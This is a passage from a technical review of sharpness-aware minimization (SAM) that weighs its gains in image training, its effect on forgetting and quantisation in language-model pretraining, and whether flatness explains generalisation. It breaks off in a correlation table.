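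In 2021, two papers extended the claims beyond convolutional networks. Chen, Hsieh and Gong argued that vision transformers trained with SAM can outperform ResNets without pretraining or strong augmentation. Bahri, Mobahi and Tay reported that SAM improves the fine-tuning of language models.

### Training with wrong labels

SAM's most striking results come from training on wrong labels. Foret and colleagues randomly replaced a share of the CIFAR-10 training labels, trained a ResNet-32 and measured its accuracy on correctly labelled test images. They compared SAM with Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, and with MentorMix, a more complex method designed for wrong labels. The MentorMix scores come from earlier work. In the two-round version of SAM, a second network trains from scratch on the first network's predicted labels.

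| Wrong labels | SGD | Mixup | SAM | SAM, two rounds | MentorMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.8% | 93.0% | 95.1% | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| 40% | 68.8% | 90.0% | 93.4% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| 60% | 48.2% | 83.8% | 90.5% | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| 80% | 26.2% | 70.2% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 81.0% |

With 80% wrong labels, SAM beat plain SGD by 51.7 points. Plain SGD is a weak baseline because it eventually memorises the wrong labels. Mixup, which needs only one gradient per step, did much better than SGD and was 7.7 points behind SAM.

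The 80% result also depended on a precise choice of ρ. For the two-round version, validation error was 21.0% at ρ = 0.05 but 73.1% at 0.02 and 56.1% at 0.1. (The paper's table labels these figures as accuracy, but they rise with the share of wrong labels, so they must be error rates.) At 20% and 40% the choice was easier, since both 0.1 and 0.2 worked well. Foret and colleagues chose ρ using 5,000 correctly labelled images, a tenth of the training set. Someone whose labels are mostly wrong may not have that many correct ones.

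Mistakes made by real annotators are less extreme than random replacement. When Bruno and colleagues tested SAM on images with such mistakes, it beat SGD by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 points on CIFAR-100. SAM therefore seems to resist wrong labels, but the 51.7-point gap does not show how large its advantage usually is.

### Equal computation

Comparing methods after the same number of epochs favours SAM, because each SAM epoch takes about twice as much computation. The CIFAR comparisons largely avoid this problem by giving the baselines twice as many epochs. For ImageNet, Foret and colleagues published scores at several training lengths, so readers can compare runs that used similar amounts of computation. The table shows test error.

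| Network | SAM, 100 epochs | Standard, 200 epochs | SAM, 200 epochs | Standard, 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.5% | 22.3% | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 20.2% | 20.9% | 19.4% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 19.2% | 20.3% | 18.5% | 20.9% |

At the smaller budget, SAM was slightly worse than standard training on ResNet-50, the smallest of the three networks, but better by 0.7 points on ResNet-101 and 1.1 points on ResNet-152. At the larger budget, it was better on all three, by 0.9 to 2.9 points.

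The larger gaps at 400 epochs partly reflect overfitting. With standard training, ResNet-101's error rose from 20.9% at 200 epochs to 22.3% at 400, so there would be no reason to choose the later model. Compared with standard training's best result at any length, SAM's lead at 200 epochs is 0.9, 1.5 and 1.8 points for the three networks.

SAM was most useful where longer ordinary training had stopped helping. For a ResNet-50 on a tight compute budget, using the extra computation for more epochs of ordinary training helped about as much as SAM. The learning rate, weight decay and augmentation followed standard settings at every training length, so stronger regularisation might have let the 400-epoch baselines improve as well.

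The same question applies to the 4.9 points that standard SAM with AdamW added to Zhong and colleagues' small vision transformer, since they did not train the AdamW baseline for twice as long. However, doubling the baseline's epochs would probably not have closed the gap, because the baseline was overfitting. It already classified 92.4% of the training images correctly, compared with 91.0% for the SAM run.

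### Tuning and cheaper alternatives

Another common suspicion is that SAM's gains come from tuning ρ, a setting the baseline lacks. In the original CIFAR experiments, Foret and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay by grid search before adding SAM, so those settings were tuned for the baseline. They then repeated the comparisons with ρ fixed at 0.05, and SAM still outperformed the baseline in all 30. It also did so on all eight fine-tuning datasets with the smaller EfficientNet. They had chosen 0.05 by tuning on these same tasks, but the gains clearly did not come from a separate search for each task.

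Chen and Zhou, however, tuned the learning rate and weight decay for SAM first and reused them for the other methods where they could. This is a fair way to test a new variant against SAM, but it puts SGD at a disadvantage. In their tests, SAM beat SGD by 2.4 points for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a larger lead than in three other 2026 papers that trained the same type of network.

Weight averaging takes much less compute than SAM, and neither method was better overall in the 42-task comparison. Ratchatorn and Tanaka have since compared SAM with a moving average of the weights in 18 combinations of network and dataset. SAM was better in 14 of them, even though they kept ρ at 0.05 throughout. The moving average was better in the other four, all on CIFAR with a ResNet-50 or a PyramidNet, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, averaging lowered the accuracy of all four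 networks they tried, while SAM raised it.

These results suggest that SAM is more than a compute-heavy form of averaging. But SAM used twice as many gradients, and Ratchatorn and Tanaka did not tune the averaging window.

Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2026) ran a more even-handed test in *Benchmarking Optimizers for MLPs in Tabular Deep Learning*, comparing 15 methods on 17 spreadsheet-style datasets. They tuned each method separately with the same number of trials, then retrained each method's best configuration with ten random seeds. They counted a win only if it was significant at the 5% level under Welch's t-test, which weighs a difference in averages against the variation between runs.

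Most of the alternatives showed no reliable improvement over AdamW. Muon was the most consistent exception, with 55 wins, 25 ties and 5 losses against AdamW across five network designs. A moving average of AdamW's weights had 12 wins, 4 ties and 1 loss on the simplest network, but 35 wins, 35 ties and 15 losses across all five.

Gorishniy and colleagues did not test SAM, and their small networks differ greatly from the image models on which SAM does best. Their results are still a reason to be cautious about any optimizer whose evidence comes mainly from the people who proposed it.

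### Repeat measurements by other groups

Several groups have remeasured SAM's gain in studies of other questions. The table shows the accuracies they reported without and with SAM for two common combinations of network and dataset.

| Source | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Gain | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foret and colleagues | 77.1% → 77.5% | 0.4 | 81.2% → 83.5% | 2.3 |
| Ratchatorn and Tanaka | 76.45% → 76.71% | 0.26 | 81.50% → 84.05% | 2.55 |
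| Wang and colleagues | 76.02% → 76.70% | 0.68 | 81.55% → 83.42% | 1.87 |
| Fu and colleagues | 77.09% → 77.81% | 0.72 | 83.31% → 85.23% | 1.92 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 77.35% → 77.99% | 0.64 | – | – |

The CIFAR-100 gain is about two points in every case, despite differences in augmentation, batch size and baseline accuracy. The 42-task comparison found a similar gain of 1.8 points. All the later papers in the table propose variants meant to beat SAM, so their authors had little reason to exaggerate SAM's score.

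The ImageNet gain is also consistent, but small. In the original experiments, standard training of a ResNet-50 improved by 0.6 points when it ran for 200 epochs instead of 100. SAM's gains in the table, 0.26 to 0.72 points, are about what standard training would have gained from using the same computation for extra epochs.

Zhong and colleagues, who partly followed the set-up of Chen, Hsieh and Gong, come closest to an independent replication for vision transformers. They also tested the trained models on two other versions of the task, and SAM's large benefit for the transformer appeared on both. On a version with corrected labels that allow for several objects in an image, SAM raised the transformer's accuracy from 80.1% to 85.1%. On ImageNet-R, which consists of artistic renditions such as paintings, SAM raised it from 32.7% to 39.2%. The corresponding gains for ResNet-50 were only 0.7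 and 1.5 points.

SAM also did well in object detection, where a network has to locate objects as well as name them. Fu and colleagues trained a detector from random weights on COCO, a standard set of images of everyday scenes. Its average precision, a score out of 100, was 22.2 with SGD and 27.5 with SAM. They used default settings for every method, so tuning SGD could narrow the gap. They also did not report how much the scores in this test varied between runs.

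### Tasks where SAM gives little or nothing

SAM's benefit for transformers depends on the set-up. When Fu and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with 8 × 8-pixel patches, SAM reached 78.3% and Adam 78.5%. With CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one image into another, both reached 86.3%. With 16 × 16-pixel patches, SAM was ahead by 0.4 points without CutMix and 1.4 points with it.

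Their radius may have been too small. The search they describe for CIFAR stopped at ρ = 0.2, while Zhong and colleagues chose 0.46 for a transformer with AdamW. The much smaller dataset could be another reason. Either way, the gain of almost five points on ImageNet does not necessarily carry over to other transformers.

In Fu and colleagues' tests, SAM also raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.18 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.22 between SAM runs. This fits the original ImageNet results, where the smallest network gained least. In the 42-task comparison, SAM scored below the baseline on seven of the 12 graph tasks.

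Averages can hide uneven effects. Wang and colleagues trained networks on only one kind of image and tested them on unfamiliar kinds. They used two collections, each with four domains. One contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and the other combines four sets of photographs.

SAM raised average accuracy on both collections, by 0.9 and 1.9 points, but scored slightly below the baseline on five of the eight domains. On the collection of photographs, the whole gain came from one domain, where accuracy rose by 8.8 points. The reported results do not include a measure of variation between runs, so it is unclear whether even that gain would repeat.

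A similar imbalance appeared on LVIS, a detection dataset in which many categories have few examples. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, SAM raised the overall average precision from 10.4 to 11.7. The score rose by 2.5 points for frequent categories and by 0.2 for moderately common ones, but was practically zero for rare categories with or without SAM.

The evidence from language fine-tuning is weaker than that from images. Fu and colleagues trained T5-small, a small language model, on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Average test accuracy was 75.2% with Adam and 76.0% with SAM, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of 1.3 points across Adam's runs.

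The SAM variants' test-set scores in the same experiment look too noisy to rank the methods. F-SAM reached 78.4%, 3.2 points above Adam, although the two had almost identical accuracy on the validation set. A real improvement of that size should have appeared on both sets.

### Gains of variants over SAM

Papers that propose new variants of SAM usually include a table in which the variant beats SAM. Wang and colleagues' LE-SAM adjusts the size of the perturbation, Chen and Zhou's XSAM keeps the perturbation but corrects the direction of the update, and Ratchatorn and Tanaka's EMASAM takes its perturbation from averaged weights. Fu and colleagues' EISAM takes a small ordinary gradient step, then a SAM step from the new position. All four papers include a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100.

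| Source | SGD | SAM | New variant | Variant's gain over SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 80.92% | 81.91% | 82.22% | 0.31 |
| Chen and Zhou | 78.55% | 80.93% | 81.24% | 0.31 |
| Wang and colleagues | 78.31% | 80.17% | 81.51% | 1.34 |
| Ratchatorn and Tanaka | 77.62% | 79.80% | 79.87% | 0.07 |

Differences between the variants' scores across the papers mostly reflect differences in training recipes. SAM's score varies by 2.1 points between the papers, more than any variant's gain. EISAM has the highest score of the variants for this network, but it comes from the paper with the highest SGD baseline. That paper used CutMix, and its plain SGD run scored higher than both SAM and EMASAM did in Ratchatorn and Tanaka's experiments.

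Within a single paper the training recipe is the same, so a gain should be judged against the variation between runs. With three runs per method and a standard deviation of 0.09 points, a gap has to exceed about 0.2 points to be significant at the 5% level. EISAM's gain over SAM for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was 0.08 points, with that same standard deviation, so it could easily be chance.

Applying Welch's t-test to the published averages and deviations gives a mixed picture:

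- EISAM's gains over SAM on the two CIFAR datasets are significant in five of ten cases. The largest is 0.82 points, for a ResNet-101 on CIFAR-100.
- LE-SAM's gains on CIFAR-10 are 0.08, 0.17 and 0.33 points, and only the last is significant.
- LE-SAM's gains on CIFAR-100 are far larger than the variation between runs.

Chance is thus a good explanation for many of the CIFAR-10 gains but not for LE-SAM's results on CIFAR-100. A significant difference can still come from unequal tuning, because repeating a run with new seeds does not correct a badly chosen setting. Fu and colleagues' CIFAR grid had nine combinations of settings for SGD, 27 for SAM and 54 for EISAM. Wang and colleagues either tuned each method or used the settings from its original paper, which may not suit a new training recipe.

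EMASAM's published score for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 is the best of the nine that Ratchatorn and Tanaka obtained while tuning its ρ. Picking the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate the true accuracy.

Later papers include older variants as baselines, which helps test how well such claims hold up. The table shows how many percentage points ASAM and F-SAM scored above or below standard SAM on CIFAR-100 in two 2026 papers.

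| Network | ASAM, Fu and colleagues | ASAM, Wang and colleagues | F-SAM, Fu and colleagues | F-SAM, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | −0.03 | +0.51 | +0.11 | +0.56 |
| WideResNet | −1.44 | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.39 |
| PyramidNet | −1.71 | +0.04 | −0.70 | +1.02 |

Across the two CIFAR datasets, ASAM scored below SAM in all ten of Fu and colleagues' comparisons and above it in all six of Wang and colleagues'. Both groups used three seeds, and several differences are many times the variation between runs. Whether ASAM beats SAM evidently depends on the training recipe and settings, and a new variant's lead in its own paper could depend on them just as much.

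Some papers leave out information needed to assess their gains. According to its conference checklist, *Make Sharpness-Aware Minimization Stronger* (2022), which proposed perturbing only some of the weights, reports neither error bars nor the total computation used. Wang and colleagues' ImageNet results also lack error bars, so readers can't tell how much a repeat run would differ. LE-SAM's gains there are about as large as SAM's gains over SGD in the same table, and if they hold up, they would matter more than most of the CIFAR results.

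## SAM in language-model pretraining

SAM's gains on images come from networks trained many times on the same data. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). In this stage, however, the model usually trains on most of its text only once, so there is little overfitting for SAM to prevent. More recent work has therefore tested how much of its ability a SAM-trained model keeps when developers later fine-tune or compress it.

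### One pass over the data

When a model makes only one pass over its training data, each minibatch contains examples it has never seen, so the loss on them before the update is already a test loss. The usual argument for flat minima relies on a shift between the training and test loss surfaces, and that shift is almost absent in this setting.

SAM's second gradient is also harder to justify here than in image training, because new text usually keeps lowering the pretraining loss, while extra epochs eventually stop helping image networks. On a fixed compute budget, a run that could have used 192 billion tokens can use only 96 billion with SAM.

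An early test fits this reasoning. MosaicML, a company that made software for training networks, reported that SAM did not improve GPT-style models that saw each example once. In the documentation for its implementation, *Sharpness Aware Minimization (SAM)*, it suggested that SAM helps by limiting overfitting to repeated examples. The documentation gives no model sizes or scores, so the test is weak evidence by itself. But a faulty implementation is an unlikely explanation, because the same code raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points, even when it applied SAM only every tenth step.

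Language models may not always be pretrained in a single pass over the data. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers increasingly have more compute than new text, so they must train on the same text for many epochs, and the loss on unseen text eventually rises. These conditions are closer to those in which SAM helps image networks. The paper's own remedy is to alter the training text.

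### Functional SAM

A lack of overfitting explains why SAM might not help language models, but not why it would harm them. In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh and colleagues found that SAM often made language models worse, even with twice the compute, and argued that SAM was reducing the wrong part of the curvature.

For each prediction, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is

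∇L(w) = J(w)ᵀ · r(w)

where r(w) is the slope of the loss with respect to the logits, which reflects the error in the predictions, and J(w) contains the slope of every logit with respect to every weight. SAM computes both factors at the perturbed weights, so its gradient is J(w + e)ᵀ · r(w + e). Functional SAM perturbs only J:

g_F = J(w + e)ᵀ · r(w)

The two-weight valley L = (ab − 1)²/2 illustrates the split. Here the output ab replaces the logits, and r is the error ab − 1. At (a, b) = (2, 0.55) with ρ = 0.1, the perturbation raises r from 0.10 to 0.31 and changes J from (0.55, 2) to (0.646, 2.027).

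| Gradient | Entry for a | Entry for b | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.055 | 0.200 | 0.275 |
| Only the error perturbed | 0.170 | 0.620 | 0.275 |
| Only J perturbed (Functional SAM) | 0.065 | 0.203 | 0.319 |
| Both perturbed (SAM) | 0.200 | 0.628 | 0.319 |

Most of the increase in the gradient's length comes from the larger error, but the change in direction, which pushes the weights towards the flatter minimum, comes entirely from J. In a real network with many logits and examples, perturbing the error also changes the direction.

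For a small weight perturbation e, perturbing the error adds the Gauss-Newton matrix times e to the gradient, while perturbing the Jacobian J adds the rest of the Hessian times e. Singh and colleagues found that the error's contribution dominates in language models. A network can reduce this contribution just by changing its logits, for instance by moving its predicted probabilities close to 0 or 1, where the loss curves less with respect to the logits. They call this reduction spurious because the function the network computes need not become any less sensitive to its weights.

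In models of up to about a billion parameters, Functional SAM beat both AdamW and ordinary SAM over an equal number of steps, whether the run length was fixed or grew with the model. Rescaling the perturbation separately for each weight, much as Adam rescales its steps, improved the results further. The comparison shows that the diagnosis was useful, but Functional SAM still needs a second gradient at each step, so the comparison doesn't show that the method beats using the same compute to train on more text.

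The diagnosis may also be specific to language. On ImageNet, Dauphin and colleagues had raised accuracy by penalising the trace of the Gauss-Newton matrix, the part that Functional SAM leaves out. Functional SAM would also stop in the two-weight valley as soon as ab = 1, because the error is then zero, so it would not drift along the floor. Text is never fully predictable, so a language model trained on a large body of it doesn't reach zero error.

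### Forgetting after fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on code, mathematics or instructions before using it. Fine-tuning can damage what the model learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) showed that longer pretraining can make this worse, so a model with a lower pretraining loss can end up weaker after fine-tuning.

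In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining with SAM reduces how much a model forgets when it is later fine-tuned. They pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens of web text, using either AdamW alone or SAM with a radius of 0.05 and AdamW as its base optimizer. They then fine-tuned the models on five datasets covering code, mathematics, instructions and music.

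Stronger fine-tuning generally teaches the new task better but makes the model forget more of what it learned in pretraining. Each model was therefore fine-tuned at dozens of learning rates, so that forgetting could be compared at the same fine-tuning loss. Forgetting here means the rise in loss on held-out pretraining text.

Models pretrained with SAM had a pretraining loss similar to or higher than those pretrained with AdamW, but they forgot less when fine-tuned. The largest reported difference was for a 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned on StarCoder, a collection of computer code. When the two versions were compared at the same fine-tuning loss, the pretraining loss had risen by 0.5 with AdamW and by 0.1 with SAM. These increases mean that the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token fell by about 39% with AdamW and 10% with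 SAM.

SAM's advantage grew with the number of pretraining tokens, and at 800 tokens per parameter it was larger for the two bigger models than for the smallest. It was weakest on Tülu-3, an instruction-tuning dataset, possibly because that text is closest to the pretraining data.

Watts and colleagues compared 60-million-parameter models with the same pretraining loss and found that those trained with SAM forgot less than those trained with AdamW. This suggests that SAM does more than slow training down, which would act like stopping AdamW early, before the model becomes fragile. SAM used about twice the compute for the same number of tokens, but this matters less here than in the image comparisons, because AdamW models became more fragile with longer pretraining. Using the extra compute to train AdamW on more tokens would probably not have made its models forget as little as SAM's.

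Compression gave similar results. Quantisation to 4 bits rounds each weight to one of 16 levels, which saves memory but slightly changes nearly every weight. For the 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 24 billion tokens, quantisation raised the loss by 0.14 when the model was pretrained with AdamW and by 0.08 with SAM. After the longest pretraining runs, the increase was two to three times smaller with SAM.

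### From curvature to forgetting

The link to curvature comes from a second-order approximation. If fine-tuning changes the weights from w to w + Δ, the pretraining loss becomes approximately

L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + ∇L(w) · Δ + (1/2) · ΔᵀHΔ

After long pretraining the gradient is small, so Watts and colleagues drop the middle term. This leaves

forgetting ≈ (1/2) · ΔᵀHΔ = (1/2) · ‖Δ‖² · κ

where H is the Hessian of the pretraining loss and κ = ΔᵀHΔ/‖Δ‖² is its curvature in the direction of fine-tuning. On the surface L = (10x² + y²)/2, a change of (0.06, 0.08) from the minimum has length 0.1 and κ = 4.24, so the loss rises by 0.0212. The same distance along x would raise it by 0.05. Forgetting therefore depends on how far the weights move and on the curvature in that one direction, which need not follow the top eigenvalue or the trace.

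This argument has an advantage over the usual one for flatness because it does not depend on a gap between training and test data. Fine-tuning itself moves the weights away from the minimum. However, nobody knows during pretraining which direction a future fine-tuning run will move the weights, so SAM might flatten other directions instead.

Watts and colleagues checked both steps of the argument on 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on StarCoder. The formula usually overestimated forgetting, so it worked as a rough upper limit. Its estimates were close when the fine-tuning learning rate was low, but much too high when fine-tuning moved the weights further. They also became less accurate with more pretraining tokens, particularly for AdamW. SAM's advantage was largest in these conditions, so the formula is least accurate for the most important cases.

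Curvature in the fine-tuning direction rose during pretraining with both optimizers but, as intended, more slowly with SAM, where it stayed lower throughout. Each model's fine-tuning run takes its own direction, which complicates the measurement. Watts and colleagues conclude that SAM reduces forgetting by lowering curvature, not by shortening the distance the weights move. Their plots support the claim about curvature but do not compare the distances.

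### Learning rates as an alternative

Watts and colleagues also pretrained a 60-million-parameter model on 192 billion tokens using AdamW at different learning rates. This is the most useful comparison in the study, although it does not involve SAM. As in the edge-of-stability work, a higher learning rate should keep curvature lower without the second gradient computation that SAM requires.

| Setting | Best for pretraining loss | Best for learning without forgetting |
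|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.003, the highest tried |
| Annealing, as a share of training | 20% | 5%, the shortest tried |

Every increase in the peak learning rate improved the trade-off between learning code and forgetting, even after higher rates began to harm the pretraining loss. Curvature in the fine-tuning direction also fell as the peak rate rose. Higher peaks and shorter annealing reduced the damage from 4-bit quantisation. The best values were at the ends of the tested ranges, so the true optimum may lie beyond them.

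The 80% figure comes from a comparison in which Watts and colleagues tuned AdamW's learning rate for pretraining loss and reused it for SAM. They say this favours AdamW, which is true for pretraining loss, but the learning rate is ten times lower than the best one they found for limiting forgetting. They therefore show that SAM beats a standard AdamW recipe, but not that it beats AdamW with a learning rate chosen to limit forgetting. A direct comparison at equal compute and equal pretraining loss would settle whether SAM's second gradient is worth the extra compute.

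Other studies support the options that need less compute. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that leaving out learning-rate decay preserved flatness and improved models after fine-tuning. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025), larger learning rates led to lower quantisation error.

Weight decay is another candidate. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) pretrained nine models, combining three strengths of weight decay with three learning rates, then fine-tuned each on six reasoning datasets. At every pretraining learning rate, models trained with stronger weight decay did better after fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues kept weight decay at 0.1, the weakest of those three values, so a stronger setting may have further improved their AdamW baseline.

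A high learning rate could also affect fine-tuning without changing flatness. *Experiment 950*, a log from the open research project Marin, proposes that a high rate makes the weights larger, so fine-tuning needs larger updates to change the model's behaviour. A fixed fine-tuning recipe could then change the model too little.

This concern is reasonable for studies that use one fine-tuning recipe, but it explains little of Watts and colleagues' result, since they fine-tuned with learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻². When they also added random noise to each layer in proportion to the size of its weights, models pretrained at higher learning rates still degraded less.

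### SAM during annealing only

If models become fragile during annealing, SAM might be needed only then. Curvature can grow more as the learning rate falls. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) observed sharpness rising as the learning rate fell. But the expected pattern did not appear when it tested cause and effect by continuing the pretraining of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, for 2,000 steps with and without decay. The paper suggests that a change in the training data and the short run may explain this.

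Watts and colleagues trained a 60-million-parameter model with AdamW for the first 90% of its steps and with SAM for the last 10%, while the learning rate fell. Only the SAM steps needed a second gradient, so total compute rose by about 10% instead of 100%. When fine-tuned on StarCoder, the model forgot less than one trained with AdamW throughout, at every level of fine-tuning loss. It also degraded less under 4-bit quantisation. The researchers report that switching late kept much of the benefit of using SAM for the whole run, which fits the earlier image results on late switching.

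They then applied the idea to OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained it on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate, once with AdamW and once with SAM. Because SAM was used only for these last 50 billion tokens, its second gradient added only a little over 1% to the total compute.

Before fine-tuning, the average score on ten benchmarks was 43.2 with AdamW and 42.9 with SAM. When both models were fine-tuned to a similar loss, the SAM model's average fell by 31% less than the AdamW model's with MetaMath, 22% less with StackMathQA (both mathematics datasets) and 35% less with Tülu-3. SAM gave no improvement with MusicPile, a music dataset.

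That is almost the reverse of the order in the small models, where MusicPile was among the best cases for SAM and Tülu-3 was the worst. Some of the difference may arise because the small-model tests measured forgetting by loss, while this one used benchmark scores. The small-model results did not predict which kinds of fine-tuning would benefit.

### The quantisation result in detail

For OLMo-2-1B, SAM reduced the drop in performance from 4-bit quantisation by 40%. Most of the improvement came from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level mathematics problems.

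| Score | AdamW | AdamW, 4-bit | SAM | SAM, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44.0 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 35.2 |
| Average of the other nine benchmarks | 43.1 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 41.2 |
| Average of all ten | 43.2 | 38.9 | 42.9 | 40.6 |

Watts and colleagues measure both drops from AdamW's original score of 43.2, so AdamW drops by 4.3 points and SAM by 2.6. Without GSM8K, the same calculation gives drops of 2.3 points for AdamW and 1.9 for SAM, making SAM's drop about 17% smaller.

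The study's configuration lists a single random seed, and one collapse on GSM8K is not enough to estimate a typical effect. The difference could still be real, since a small error in one step of a calculation can spoil the final answer. The results for small models are better evidence that SAM helps with quantisation, because loss on general text rose less with SAM across many runs.

### Tests by another group

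Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, tested several forms of SAM on two released models, GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and Pythia (70 million). They continued pretraining each model for about 0.4 billion tokens, then quantised it to 4 bits. The table gives perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss; lower is better.

| Optimizer | GPT-2 small | After quantisation | Pythia | After quantisation |
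|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 23.12 | 23.94 | 34.03 | 37.81 |
| AdamW with SAM | 23.12 | 23.94 | 33.80 | 37.34 |
| Muon | 22.96 | 23.87 | 33.60 | 37.28 |
| Muon with spectral SAM | 23.09 | 23.87 | 33.65 | 37.22 |

On GPT-2 small, SAM made no difference to AdamW's perplexity before or after quantisation. With Muon, spectral SAM reduced the percentage rise in perplexity caused by quantisation from 3.98% to 3.38%, but only because perplexity was worse before quantisation. The quantised Muon models with and without spectral SAM were equally good, which is a reason to compare final perplexity as well as the percentage rise. On Pythia, SAM lowered AdamW's quantised perplexity by 0.47, about half of which was already present before quantisation. Switching from AdamW to Muon without SAM lowered quantised perplexity slightly more.

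These results are much weaker than those of Watts and colleagues, but the experiment ran for only about 1,500 steps, compared with roughly 24,000 for OLMo-2-1B. If SAM lowers curvature through a slow drift, 1,500 steps may be too few. The two groups also used different quantisation methods. The study is therefore a useful test of whether SAM produces quick gains, but not a failed replication.

None of these SAM experiments used a model much larger than a billion parameters, and an optimizer's effect on forgetting can change with scale. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW and Muon, without SAM, on models with 30 to 600 million parameters. Muon always had the lower pretraining loss, but AdamW had the better trade-off after fine-tuning on mathematics once pretraining passed a certain length. That threshold was 320 tokens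 per parameter for the smallest model and 10 for the largest. A developer who tested only small models on short runs would therefore have chosen Muon, the wrong optimizer for larger models trained on more data.

Watts and colleagues also tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example text. They leave two other methods used after pretraining, reinforcement learning and training on human preferences, to future work. Those methods may move the weights by different distances and in different directions, and the formula for forgetting depends on both.

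## Whether flatness explains the gains

The usual account of SAM combines three claims: SAM finds flatter weights, flatter weights generalise better, and SAM generalises better because its weights are flatter. The first is well supported, including by the eigenvalue measurements of Foret and colleagues. The other two are much harder to establish, because SAM changes the gradient at every step and could change much more about a network than its curvature.

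### Rescaling a network without changing it

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues made the best-known objection to the link between flatness and generalisation. The objection relies on the fact that multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. In a two-layer ReLU network, multiplying the first layer's weights by 10 and dividing the second layer's by 10 therefore leaves the output unchanged for every input.

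The smallest case is one neuron with input weight a and output weight b, which outputs b · ReLU(ax). With an input of 1 and a target of 1, the loss for positive weights is (ab − 1)²/2, which is the same two-weight valley as before.

| Quantity | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for an input x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x) |
| Curvature along a | 1 | 0.01 |
| Curvature along b | 1 | 100 |
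| Top eigenvalue of the Hessian | 2 | 100.01 |
| Highest loss within a distance of 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |

The two settings make identical predictions, so they have the same test error, but one is about 50 times as sharp as the other. In a larger network, the same rescaling divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by 100 and multiplies the second layer's by 100. Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can make the Hessian's top eigenvalue and trace arbitrarily large. So if one minimum has lower test error than another, it can be rescaled to be the sharper of the two without changing its test error.

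Measuring flatness by volume has the same problem. If every possible rescaling is applied to a small low-loss region around a minimum, the copies join into one region of infinite volume, so by this measure every minimum is infinitely flat.

The argument shows that such weights exist but not that training ends at them. In this example, rescaling can raise the top eigenvalue without limit but cannot lower it below 2. So the argument refutes the idea that sharp weights must generalise badly, but very flat weights might still always generalise well. Weight normalisation, which divides each weight vector by its length, removes this lower limit, because scaling up the raw weights then flattens the minimum without changing the output.

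### Measures that ignore scale

The main reply is to measure each weight's change relative to its size, as ASAM does. For small changes around a minimum, this adaptive sharpness depends on the Hessian with each entry multiplied by the sizes of the two weights it involves. In the example, the entry for a becomes 1 × 1² = 1 in the first setting and 0.01 × 10² = 1 in the second. The other entries also become 1, so the top eigenvalue is 2 in both settings.

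Jacobsen and Arvanitidis's proposed repair, the Monge norm, does not achieve this, although they describe it as invariant to such changes of parameters. Its perturbation points the same way as SAM's, so it still depends on how the layers are scaled.

Adaptive sharpness solves the rescaling problem but does not necessarily predict test error well. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest test in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. They checked whether sharpness correlated with test error and, as a weaker condition, whether the flattest networks had low test error. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training data, which therefore share a loss surface.

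A classifier that gets every training example right can still lower the curvature of its loss just by enlarging its logits, so the researchers measured sharpness both with and without dividing each example's logits by their standard deviation.

The table shows Kendall's τ between adaptive sharpness and test error. A positive value means flatter networks tended to do better. CLIP is a model pretrained to match images with captions, BERT is a language model, and MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

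| Networks | Number | What varied | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 56 | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout | Near zero or negative |
| CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | Learning rate, epochs, augmentation and others | Weak on ImageNet, negative on three altered versions of it |
| BERT fine-tuned on MNLI | 50 | Random seed | At most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 200 | Learning rate, SAM's radius, augmentation, Mixup | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the measure |
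| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 200 | As for ResNet-18 | −0.68 without logit scaling |

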